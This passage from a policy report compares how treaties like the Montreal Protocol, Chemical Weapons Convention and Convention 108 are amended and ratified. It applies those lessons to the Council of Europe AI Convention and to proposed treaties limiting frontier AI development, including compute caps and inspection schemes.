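Governments had several reasons to accept this power. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole only two years before the treaty and were still working out its cause, so governments expected the limits to need revision. Under the original voting rule, the majority had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which protected the large producers. The power also covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding a new group takes an amendment that binds only the states that ratify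 it, as with the 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs. Parties also had to restrict trade in the listed chemicals with non-parties, which discouraged states from staying out.

**The Chemical Weapons Convention.** This treaty, which opened for signature in 1993, bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon. It also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that decide what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Members can change the schedules by a procedure for technical matters:

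1. A member sends its proposal to the head of the treaty's organisation in The Hague, who has 60 days to assess the consequences and report to all members.
2. The organisation's Executive Council, which has 41 members, has 90 days to recommend acceptance or rejection.
3. Every member then has 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
4. If anyone objects, all the members decide together, by consensus if they can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting.
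5. The change normally binds every member 180 days after the organisation announces its approval.

Members first used the procedure after the 2018 nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals that included the Novichok type used there. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed its own list. The Council backed the western proposal in January 2019, but a member objected, so the decision went to the full membership. That November, the members adopted the western proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus. The changes took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

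States could accept this because the schedules do not determine what is illegal. Novichok was already a banned weapon in 2018, and the change only brought it under the rules on declarations and inspections. Any member can also force a full debate by objecting.

Both procedures combine fixed general duties with a list or timetable that members can revise. Convention 108 had a list suited to this approach in Article 6, on sensitive data, which left out genetic and biometric data until the 2018 protocol added them. Members could have added them by vote years earlier. Governments seem much less likely to let a committee vote in a duty to create an independent regulator or report data breaches, since each requires legislation and public money.

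Binding votes also raise a constitutional objection, because they commit a country to rules its parliament has not approved. In 2006 a United States appeals court refused to treat Montreal decisions on exemptions for a pesticide as law that American judges could enforce. It noted that enforcing them would raise doubts about handing lawmaking power to an international body. Those decisions were not adjustments, but the court's concern could arise with any treaty that lets members vote on new duties.

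### The cases side by side

| Treaty | Opened or adopted | Ratifications needed | Time to entry into force | Parties | Main benefit to members | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | January 1981 | 5 | 4 years 8 months | 55 | Freer data flows, within limits set by EU law | All parties accept; optional protocols |
| 2018 protocol | October 2018 | 38, or all parties | Not in force after 8 years | 34 ratifications | A common modern standard | All parties accept; silence can count if ministers agree unanimously |
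| Budapest Convention | November 2001 | 5, including 3 Council of Europe members | 2 years 7 months | 84 | Evidence from abroad | All parties accept; optional protocols |
| Second Protocol | May 2022 | 5 | Not in force after 4 years | 4 ratifications | Direct orders to foreign companies | All parties accept |
| Malabo Convention | June 2014 | 15 | Almost 9 years | 16 (July 2024) | Shared African rules | No changes so far |
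| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | 11, covering two thirds of world consumption | 1 year 3 months | 198 | Trade in listed chemicals; aid for poorer members | Votes bind all on listed chemicals; new ones need ratification |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | 65 | 4 years 3 months | 193 | Inspections of other members; trade in listed chemicals | Silence or a vote for technical changes |

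The number of ratifications a treaty requires explains little about how quickly it enters into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 13 times as many as Convention 108 and took slightly less time. The High Seas Treaty, on protecting the ocean beyond national waters, opened in September 2023 and had its 60 ratifications two years later, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. But almost any country can join that treaty, while only the 55 parties to Convention 108 can supply the 38 ratifications its revision needs, which is a more demanding threshold than 60 out of nearly 200.

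Seven treaties are too few to show how much each feature matters, especially since they differ in subject, region and decade, and some were chosen because they are well known. The Montreal Protocol is a famous success, but Hoffman and colleagues found that most treaties did not achieve their intended effects, so adopting its voting rule would not necessarily produce similar results. The protocol's success may also explain its voting rule, since governments that already agree on a problem are more willing to be outvoted on the details.

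The Budapest Convention shows that a Council of Europe treaty can attract dozens of non-member states, and its Second Protocol shows that neither a useful service nor a threshold of five ratifications guarantees that states will join quickly. A few cases like these can disprove a general claim, but estimating how much a treaty's benefits, threshold and subject affect ratification would require many more, including obscure and failed treaties. The Council of Europe has drafted more than 200 treaties and publishes their ratification dates, so a researcher could start there.

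## The Council of Europe's AI Convention: text and first two years

Like Convention 108 on personal data, the AI Convention is the first binding international treaty in its field. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, the European Union's.

### A year of bargaining

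The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had called for a binding instrument on AI, possibly open to non-members. A preparatory committee studied the idea from 2019 to 2021, and in 2022 the ministers told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to write the treaty. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the talks partly from interviews.

The new committee first met in April 2022, but little happened for a year. The EU was still writing its own AI Act, and the European Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024, the month the European Parliament passed the AI Act. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. The revision of Convention 108 had also waited for an EU law, the GDPR, but took seven and a half years.

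All 46 member governments had a vote, and eleven other states took part as non-voting observers. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The Council of Europe's commentary on the treaty (2024) calls all eleven non-European, although the Holy See is in Europe. Article 30 let the observers sign as soon as the treaty opened, without the invitation that a non-member state needs to join Convention 108.

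Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also attended. Governments kept them out of the drafting group, partly because negotiating positions had been leaking. Governments also classified the group's papers. Hoxtell reports that company attendance fell sharply after the committee published a draft in July 2023. By then, companies had realised that the treaty would not directly impose new duties on them.

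A December 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, had three alternative versions of one preamble clause. One promised "lawful, ethical, non-discriminatory, accountable, safe and transparent" design and use. The adopted clause kept the commitment to human rights but replaced that list with "fostering trustworthiness".

### Private companies

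The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default but to let each state exempt them. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and firms working on their behalf, unless a state chose to include other companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

The US position reflected the limits of US law. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the Biden administration's main policy was an executive order that applied largely to federal agencies. US negotiators could not easily promise rules for companies that the administration had no power to regulate.

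The United States had no vote, so its influence came mostly from other governments wanting it to sign. Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred a treaty with many members to a demanding one. They gave up little at home, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required.

Article 3(1)(b) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to address the risks that private companies' AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to declare how it will do so. A party can apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

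Every party must do something about private companies, so Hoxtell's description of this arrangement as an opt-in, with most private activity exempt, is right only about the detailed duties. According to the Council of Europe, a party need not pass new laws, and administrative or even voluntary measures can be enough. The drafters expected governments that chose the lighter option to do more over time, but the treaty does not require it.

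### National security

On national security, the United States wanted wider coverage than the EU did. By Hoxtell's account, American officials argued that a treaty covering security uses would keep out governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, unless they accepted limits on those uses. The EU's member states had insisted that the AI Act exclude military, defence and national security uses, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way. This account relies on interviews, and the motive it describes is flattering to the American officials.

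Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. According to the commentary, the treaty still covers ordinary policing where national security is not involved. If a party's police used facial recognition to find a peaceful protester, as Moscow's police did with Nikolay Glukhin, the treaty would therefore apply unless the government said that national security was involved.

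On this subject the AI Convention is weaker than Convention 108+, which covers security agencies and allows only limited exceptions for them.

Civil society groups also wanted binding duties to apply from the earliest stage of research, but governments feared that this would slow innovation. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

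### Duties on risk and remedies

The treaty requires each party to make sure that AI is consistent with the human rights that party already protects, but it creates no new ones. It also sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Parties may "adopt or maintain" measures to give effect to these principles, so a government can rely on laws it already has.

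Article 16, on risk, is more specific. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how a system will be used and how severe and probable the harm is. They must apply throughout the system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and after significant changes, and consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with getting impact assessments into the article.

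Article 16(4) requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. Each party decides for itself, so a government that considered the question seriously and banned nothing would have complied.

Article 14, on remedies, could help the job applicant whom a retailer's software rejected for scoring 54. Under it, people affected by systems that could significantly affect human rights should, where appropriate, receive enough information to contest a decision that a system made or "substantially informed". That wording would cover the applicant even if a manager had glanced at the score and clicked "reject", a step that could defeat the similar right in Convention 108+. However, Article 14 applies only where a state's other international obligations already call for a remedy.

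The applicant's rights also depend on who rejected her. If she had applied to a ministry, Article 14 would apply in every party to the treaty. But she applied to a private retailer. If she lived in Norway, Article 14 would apply if Norway ratified with its present declaration, which extends the treaty's duties to companies. Ukraine has declared that it will take other appropriate measures, so her protection there would depend on which measures the government chose.

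### What the drafters kept and changed

| Feature | Convention 108, 1981 text | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Principles that states carry out in national law | Same |
| States outside the Council of Europe | Join by invitation | The 11 observer states can sign directly; others need an invitation |
| Who can block an invitation | Parties with a seat on the Committee of Ministers | Every party |
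| The EU | Cannot join | Joins in its own right |
| Private companies | Covered | Each party chooses how to address them |
| National security | Covered, with exceptions | Parties need not apply the treaty |
| National oversight body | Not required | Required, and must be independent |
| Reports by parties | None | One within two years, then periodically |
| Entry into force | Five Council of Europe members | Five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members |
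| Amendments | Every party must accept | Same |
| Leaving | About six months' notice | About three months' notice |

Some of the changes address problems that arose under Convention 108. Article 23(8) lets the parties restrict the participation of a state that the Council has expelled. The Convention 108 committee had no such clause when it had to decide on Russia's participation. A new party from outside Europe would also have a say in which states join later, which Uruguay and Senegal lack under Convention 108.

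A Conference of the Parties will oversee the treaty. It can recommend how to interpret and apply the text, help settle disputes and consider amendments. It cannot impose penalties, and the treaty gives no court jurisdiction over disputes. Parties must report to it on how they apply the treaty to public bodies and how they deal with private companies, but the Conference will decide the form of the reports. Hoxtell points out that the first states to ratify will probably set the standard for disclosure, and that a demanding standard could deter others from ratifying.

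The parties must agree on the Conference's rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The EU will ask for 27 votes, one per member state, according to the Commission's proposal as published on EU Monitor, a website that tracks EU legislation. It would hold 27 of 31 votes if it and four states brought the treaty into force, and 27 of 47 if every current signatory joined. Russia objected to a similar arrangement in Convention 108+, and the EU had to accept a four-fifths majority. Because the Conference's rules require consensus, any early party could demand a similar concession.

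Amendments to the AI Convention need the acceptance of every party, the same requirement that blocked the 1999 amendments to Convention 108. The drafters partly allowed for this by stating in the preamble that further instruments may supplement the treaty, but these would bind only the states that joined them.

The definition of AI is the wording most likely to need correcting. The drafters took it from the OECD, which had revised its definition in November 2023. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The drafters meant this broad definition to outlast changes in technology. According to the commentary, however, it does not cover simpler software that only follows rules written by people. A program that rejected every applicant without a degree would fall outside the AI Convention, but Convention 108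 would cover it because that treaty applies to any automatic processing of personal data.

### Who has signed

The dates below come from Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's list of signatures and ratifications.

| Period | New signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
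| November 2024 | Montenegro |
| February and March 2025 | Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland |
| May to September 2025 | Ukraine, Uruguay |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania |

In June 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) announced the treaty's 21st signature, by Albania. *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gives the same total for the treaty's second anniversary, and the Dutch list was unchanged in late October.

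Some websites misreport the treaty's status. *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* (2026) claims that France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan had all ratified by March 2026. Nobody had ratified by then, and the four EU countries had not signed separately from the EU. Other blogs report that the treaty is in force or has more than 50 signatories. The second error may come from counting the participants in the talks, since the 46 members, 11 observer states and the EU add up to 58. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 5 December 2026, the three-month wait would have delayed entry into force until 1 April 2027.

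France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature, although a Council of Europe brochure counts all G7 members among the signatories.

Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 have signed the AI convention, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Seven of the 15 are candidates for EU membership and will have to adopt EU law, including the AI Act, if they join. EU candidates accounted for many of Convention 108's ratifications between 2001 and 2005, so today's candidates may do the same for the AI convention.

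The non-European signatories are Israel, the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay, which all signed within a year of the convention opening for signature. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru also took part in the talks but have not signed.

### The EU as a single party

The EU ratified the AI Convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Moldova, the host, ratified the 2018 protocol to Convention 108 at the same session but has not ratified the AI Convention.

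The European Parliament had given its consent on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The majority was smaller than the 624 to 12 by which it had authorised EU members to ratify the 2018 protocol.

The treaty changes little inside the EU. Under the draft decision approving it, available on EU Monitor, the EU would implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. In its declaration on private companies, the EU promised to apply the treaty's duties to them through the AI Act. Article 27 of the treaty allows EU members to use EU rules among themselves.

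The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required, although EU law applies in 27 countries. Article 30 allows each of the 27 to sign as a Council of Europe member, but none has. They have little reason to while the EU acts for them, so the count loses up to 27 separate ratifications. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification does not help meet the requirement for three members. At least three of the next four ratifications must come from Council members, in practice from the 19 outside the EU.

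### Three treaties after 27 months

The table compares the AI Convention with Convention 108 and its revision, each 27 months after opening for signature. The AI Convention reached that point on 5 December 2026, but its figures date from late October.

| | Convention 108 | 2018 protocol | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months after opening | April 1983 | January 2021 | December 2026 |
| Ratifications | 2 | 10 | 1 |
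| From states outside the EU or its forerunner | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Countries covered | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Ratifications needed | 5 | 38, or all parties | 5 |

The AI Convention comes last in the second row and first in the fourth. Eight of the protocol's ten early ratifications came from EU members. If the EU had ratified the protocol as one party, the count would have been three at most. The AI Convention's 27 countries also make its record look better than it is, because the EU joined only for matters within its own powers and already had its own law in place. The third row is the fairest comparison, and there the AI Convention is still behind by one or two.

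These numbers are too small to support a forecast. The AI Convention is also at an age when most signatories of a Council of Europe convention have not yet ratified. For both Convention 108 and its revision, states that ratified after signing typically took about two and a half years. The states that signed the AI Convention on its opening day will reach that point in spring 2027. If the treaty took as long as Convention 108 to get its fifth ratification, the fifth would come in early 2029.

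The opening-day signatories from outside Europe may likewise take years to ratify. The United States, Japan and Canada also signed the Budapest Convention on the day it opened, in November 2001, but the United States ratified it in 2006, Japan in 2012 and Canada in 2015. That treaty gave them help with criminal investigations, which the AI Convention does not, so ratification could take longer this time. Still, five states from outside Europe signed the AI Convention within a year, which shows more early interest than Convention 108 attracted, as its first non-European party joined after 32 years. Signing does not bind the five to the AI Convention, whereas Convention 108 binds all eight of its non-European parties.

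Observer states that have not signed can do so at any time, but other states outside the Council of Europe must wait until the treaty enters into force. They then need an invitation from the ministers and the agreement of every party (Council of Europe, 2025). Chile, Ecuador, Brazil, Ghana, South Korea and Cameroon have shown interest in becoming observers, according to Hoxtell. Brazil, Ecuador and Ghana have also shown interest in Convention 108 but have not joined it.

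### What the signatories plan

Switzerland has the clearest plan for ratifying the convention. Its government confirmed in February 2025 that it intended to ratify the treaty and amend national law to comply with it, and expected to consult the public by the end of 2026, according to CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament would then have to approve the changes, so ratification before 2028 would be quick.

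**The United Kingdom** has given no date for ratifying the convention. In February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords for one. Lord Leong, replying for the government, described its work with the Council of Europe and other organisations but did not answer the question (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). The question came up again that June (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). In a written answer, the government promised to comply through existing human rights law and the regulators of each sector (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*). That would make ratification easier, since Britain would not have to wait for a general AI law.

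**Norway** went further than any other state when it signed, declaring that it would apply the treaty's main duties to private companies. It has not ratified the treaty. It has also not ratified the 2018 protocol, which it applies provisionally, and this suggests caution about how much weight to give the declaration.

**Japan and Canada** signed on 11 February 2025, during an AI summit in Paris. Neither appears to have announced a date to ratify. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and relies mostly on voluntary cooperation from companies, which would suit the lighter option in Article 3. Canada has no general AI law, because its proposed one lapsed when its parliament was suspended in January 2025.

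The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but President Trump has since revoked the executive order that shaped the American position in the talks. Hoxtell, citing an interview, calls ratification under Trump "highly unlikely". The Dutch list shows no withdrawal of the signature, but in February 2025 the administration refused to endorse even the Paris summit's non-binding declaration on AI, so it seems unlikely to ratify a binding treaty.

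### Too weak, or only as strong as governments would accept

Before the treaty opened for signature, civil society groups including AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ECNL criticized it and called for enforceable rights, independent oversight and bans on some uses of AI. Their main complaint was that the treaty lets governments decide how far to cover private firms, although most of the risk, they argued, comes from AI that those firms design and use. They also feared that governments would use the security exemption to excuse abuses. When the treaty opened, commentators quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* said it lacked enforcement and created loopholes.

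Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the talks, replied that the rules had to be binding but flexible enough for governments to fit them to their own legal systems. European negotiators accepted a looser text because they thought a stricter one would attract few countries outside Europe. The United States had made clear that it could not sign a treaty that regulated companies by default.

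The drafters were probably right that not covering companies by default would win signatures. All four governments that opposed such coverage have signed, and it seems unlikely that the United States would have done so otherwise. But the concession to the United States has so far produced only a signature, from an administration that left office four months later. The other parties will be left with the weaker text for as long as the treaty lasts, because any one of them can block an amendment.

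The critics' case is strongest outside the EU. Companies operating in the EU must already obey the AI Act, so the treaty could change most in countries without such a law, but Article 3 lets governments there do the least about companies. A government without AI rules would still take on real duties under the treaty, because it would have to set up an independent oversight body, assess the risks of its own AI systems and report to the other parties.

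At least one of the critics now prefers a weak treaty in force to none. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, its 2025 submission to a parliamentary inquiry on human rights and AI, ECNL urged the British government to ratify the treaty promptly. It also asked for a broad national law on AI, which the treaty does not require.

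## Which lessons carry over to other AI treaties

Anyone who applies the record of Convention 108 to AI treaties is arguing by analogy. The argument has four steps:

1. Personal data and AI pose similar problems for governments.
2. States joined Convention 108 when membership cost them little or brought a benefit.
3. Changes to the Convention stalled because all or most of its parties had to ratify them.
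4. New AI treaties should therefore reward their members, take effect after a few ratifications, and change by simpler means.

How well each step holds depends on what the AI treaty is for.

### Two kinds of AI treaty

Data and AI models both cross borders in seconds, and firms can move either to a country with weak rules. Hoxtell describes a timing problem that also applies to both. Early on, nobody can tell what a new technology will do, and by the time its effects are clear, the technology is hard to change.

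These similarities matter most for rights treaties such as Convention 108 and the AI Convention, which oblige each state to protect people within its borders. Such a treaty does some good however few states join, because Norway can protect a job applicant in Oslo whether or not China is a member.

A limits treaty would restrict the development of the most dangerous AI, and one state's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

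A treaty that sets limits therefore works only if the few leading states join and can check on one another. Convention 108 is a poor guide to both, since neither the United States nor China has joined it and the 1981 text does not provide for inspections. Arms control is a closer precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons has 191 parties, including both countries, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear sites.

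### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have published a full draft of a treaty to limit AI development. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until they can do so safely. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the computing used in training, which inspectors can measure.

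The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many for its V3 model. A state must report runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations in advance and give reviewers access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve each of these runs in writing. Runs below 10^22 operations need no permission.

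To make cheating hard, each state would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. It would send a register of these clusters to a new technical body within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. The United States and China would receive everything the body learned and would also run their own intelligence operations.

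Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspected another of hiding a site could ask for an inspection, and inspectors would have to be given access within 24 hours. But the inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. They modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. If an inspection is blocked, the draft relies on spying and whistleblowers. As a last resort, it allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities.

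The draft also has to deal with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not join as a state, just as it could not join Convention 108 as one. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". Both drafts are more useful for showing what a limits treaty would require than as texts that governments could sign.

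### How the limits would end

Scher and colleagues leave open exactly when governments should lift the limits. Finke (2026) takes up that question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assuming a similar cap on computing. Finke reviewed earlier weapons and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty.

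| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Led by the United States and China, open to all | Assumes NATO members and China |
| Threshold for entry into force | No article on it | Assumes those states have signed |
| Verification | Chip registers, inspectors, intelligence | Assumes no state can switch off another's chips |
| Changing the limits | Technical body proposes, council approves | Cap rises in steps as conditions are met |
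| Duration | Unlimited | Fixed term, after which a new body sets conditions for going on |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up its large chip clusters | 4 months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |

The two proposals differ most on how much notice a state must give before leaving. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken. If a state outside the treaty started to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want a year so that inspectors can confirm that a departing state has lost the means to build superintelligence. Finke's shorter notice would make joining less daunting, but it would also give members less assurance about one another. Convention 108's record doesn't show which period is better, since no member has left and few have had much reason to.

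### What membership costs

The second step, on the benefits and burdens of joining, applies well to rights treaties. Türkiye ratified Convention 108 when the EU made it a condition for visa-free travel, and dozens of states joined the Budapest Convention, which helps them obtain evidence from abroad. Many parties to Convention 108 probably already had suitable laws and would have joined without any reward, but this supports the other half of the claim, since membership required little change from them. However, a treaty that is easy to join may not change much, which is also the main complaint about the AI Convention.

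Countries would give up a lot by joining a treaty that limits AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would mean giving up America's lead in AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for years.

The main benefit of a treaty limiting AI would be that rivals stop too, and a government will value this only if it believes the danger is real. Finke assumes that leaders would fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A leading state without that fear would do better to let the others hold back while it carried on. Better drafting cannot solve this problem, so whether such a treaty is possible depends mainly on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing believe the danger is real.

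Scher and colleagues propose letting only members own large chip clusters or the equipment to make advanced chips, which would give other countries a more tangible reason to join. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly.

### Which states must ratify

The third step, on ratification, is only half right, because a low threshold removes an obstacle but doesn't give any government a reason to ratify. If the 2018 protocol had needed only five ratifications, it would have been in force since 2020. But the AI Convention and the Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention each need only five, and neither is in force.

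For a treaty that sets limits, which states ratify matters more than how many do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and it took effect in March 1970, 20 months after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. Thirty years later, it is still not in force.

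The Montreal Protocol instead required 11 ratifications from states that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states that hold two thirds of the world's advanced chips. The treaty could not then take effect without the United States, but it might without China, which has far fewer chips. Drafters would probably have to name China as a required party as well. For a treaty that limits AI, naming two or three states seems the safest rule, because each additional state named could prevent the treaty from taking effect.

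### Keeping the limits current

Courts can apply a broad principle to new technology, as the Strasbourg court did with DNA records, but they cannot reinterpret a numerical limit this way. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a cap of 10^24 operations stayed unchanged for eight years, about as long as the 2018 protocol has gone without entering into force. If the trend continued, developers could then train a model within the cap that is as capable as one that today takes about 6,500 times that much computing. The draft would ban much of the research behind this trend, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue.

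Updating without ratification is therefore easier to justify for a limits treaty than for a rights treaty. In the draft, the head of the technical body can change the cap at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

The council can also amend the treaty by consensus, so the United States and China could rewrite every other member's obligations. Unlike members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the others could not force a full debate. Scher and colleagues keep the group small for speed, but a government would have to trust both powers a great deal to accept the arrangement. To leave later, it would have to give up its large chip clusters.

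### Red lines and a UN convention

Campaigners have asked governments to agree on international "red lines", meaning uses or capabilities of AI that every state would prohibit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, called for an agreement by the end of 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for red lines in September 2026. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any.

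Some red lines, such as a ban on mass surveillance, would suit a rights treaty because they would protect people in each country that enforced them. Others would need a limits treaty. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), for example, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. That limit would fail if one leading country ignored it. If a single treaty contained both kinds of ban, China would have to accept the ban on surveillance in order to join the limit on AI development.

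Singapore has suggested starting with a broader treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt and that governments should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Such a treaty would set out general principles and create institutions, leaving the details for later. Balakrishnan also said that a lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake. The Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would struggle to meet that condition.

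The ozone treaties developed this way. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 and added limits through the Montreal Protocol two years later. But UN members are already divided over AI. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

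Talks on autonomous weapons have also moved slowly. After more than a decade of meetings, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### Eight years against the forecasts

The 2018 protocol opened for signature four months after OpenAI released its first GPT model, and it still has not taken effect. A treaty opened today with the same delay would not yet be in force in January 2035. Negotiations also take time, so the table applies the pace of five agreements to hypothetical AI talks that begin in January 2027.

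| Agreement | Talks | Opening to entry into force | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | 1 year 3 months | Early 2029 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 2 years 6 months | 4 months | Late 2029 |
| AI Convention | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 3 months so far | Late 2031 at the earliest |
| Convention 108 | 4 to 5 years | 4 years 8 months | 2035 or 2036 |
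| 2018 protocol | Almost 8 years | Just over 8 years so far | 2043 at the earliest |

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All the forecasters in the update think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, a treaty negotiated at any pace in the table would come too late to affect either development.

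Other forecasts give negotiators more time. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that some independent experts' median dates for AI that automates AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. A treaty that moved as fast as the Montreal Protocol would arrive early in that period, but one that took as long as Convention 108 would arrive after it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. If so, even Convention 108's pace could be fast enough, and wording that adapts to new technology would matter more than speed.

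Governments sometimes move faster after a scare. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text of a treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks. It took effect that October. But the three countries had been discussing a ban since 1958, so much of the work was already done.

An AI treaty would need similar preparation, especially on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends starting early because some tools require steps that can only be done in sequence, and suggests that good verification could encourage governments to reach an agreement. Convention 108's record is less encouraging on that point, as its committee has had a plan for evaluating members since 2014 and still cannot use it.

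### How much one treaty can predict

The most general objection is that Convention 108 is only one treaty, from one organisation, on a different subject. That is a good reason not to predict dates from it, and the table above shows possible timescales but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. The objection is weaker against an explanation of why governments delay. Dutch ministers' papers suggest that a state has little reason to hurry when a treaty's benefits begin only once others have ratified. The same incentive could arise under a treaty on any subject, including AI.

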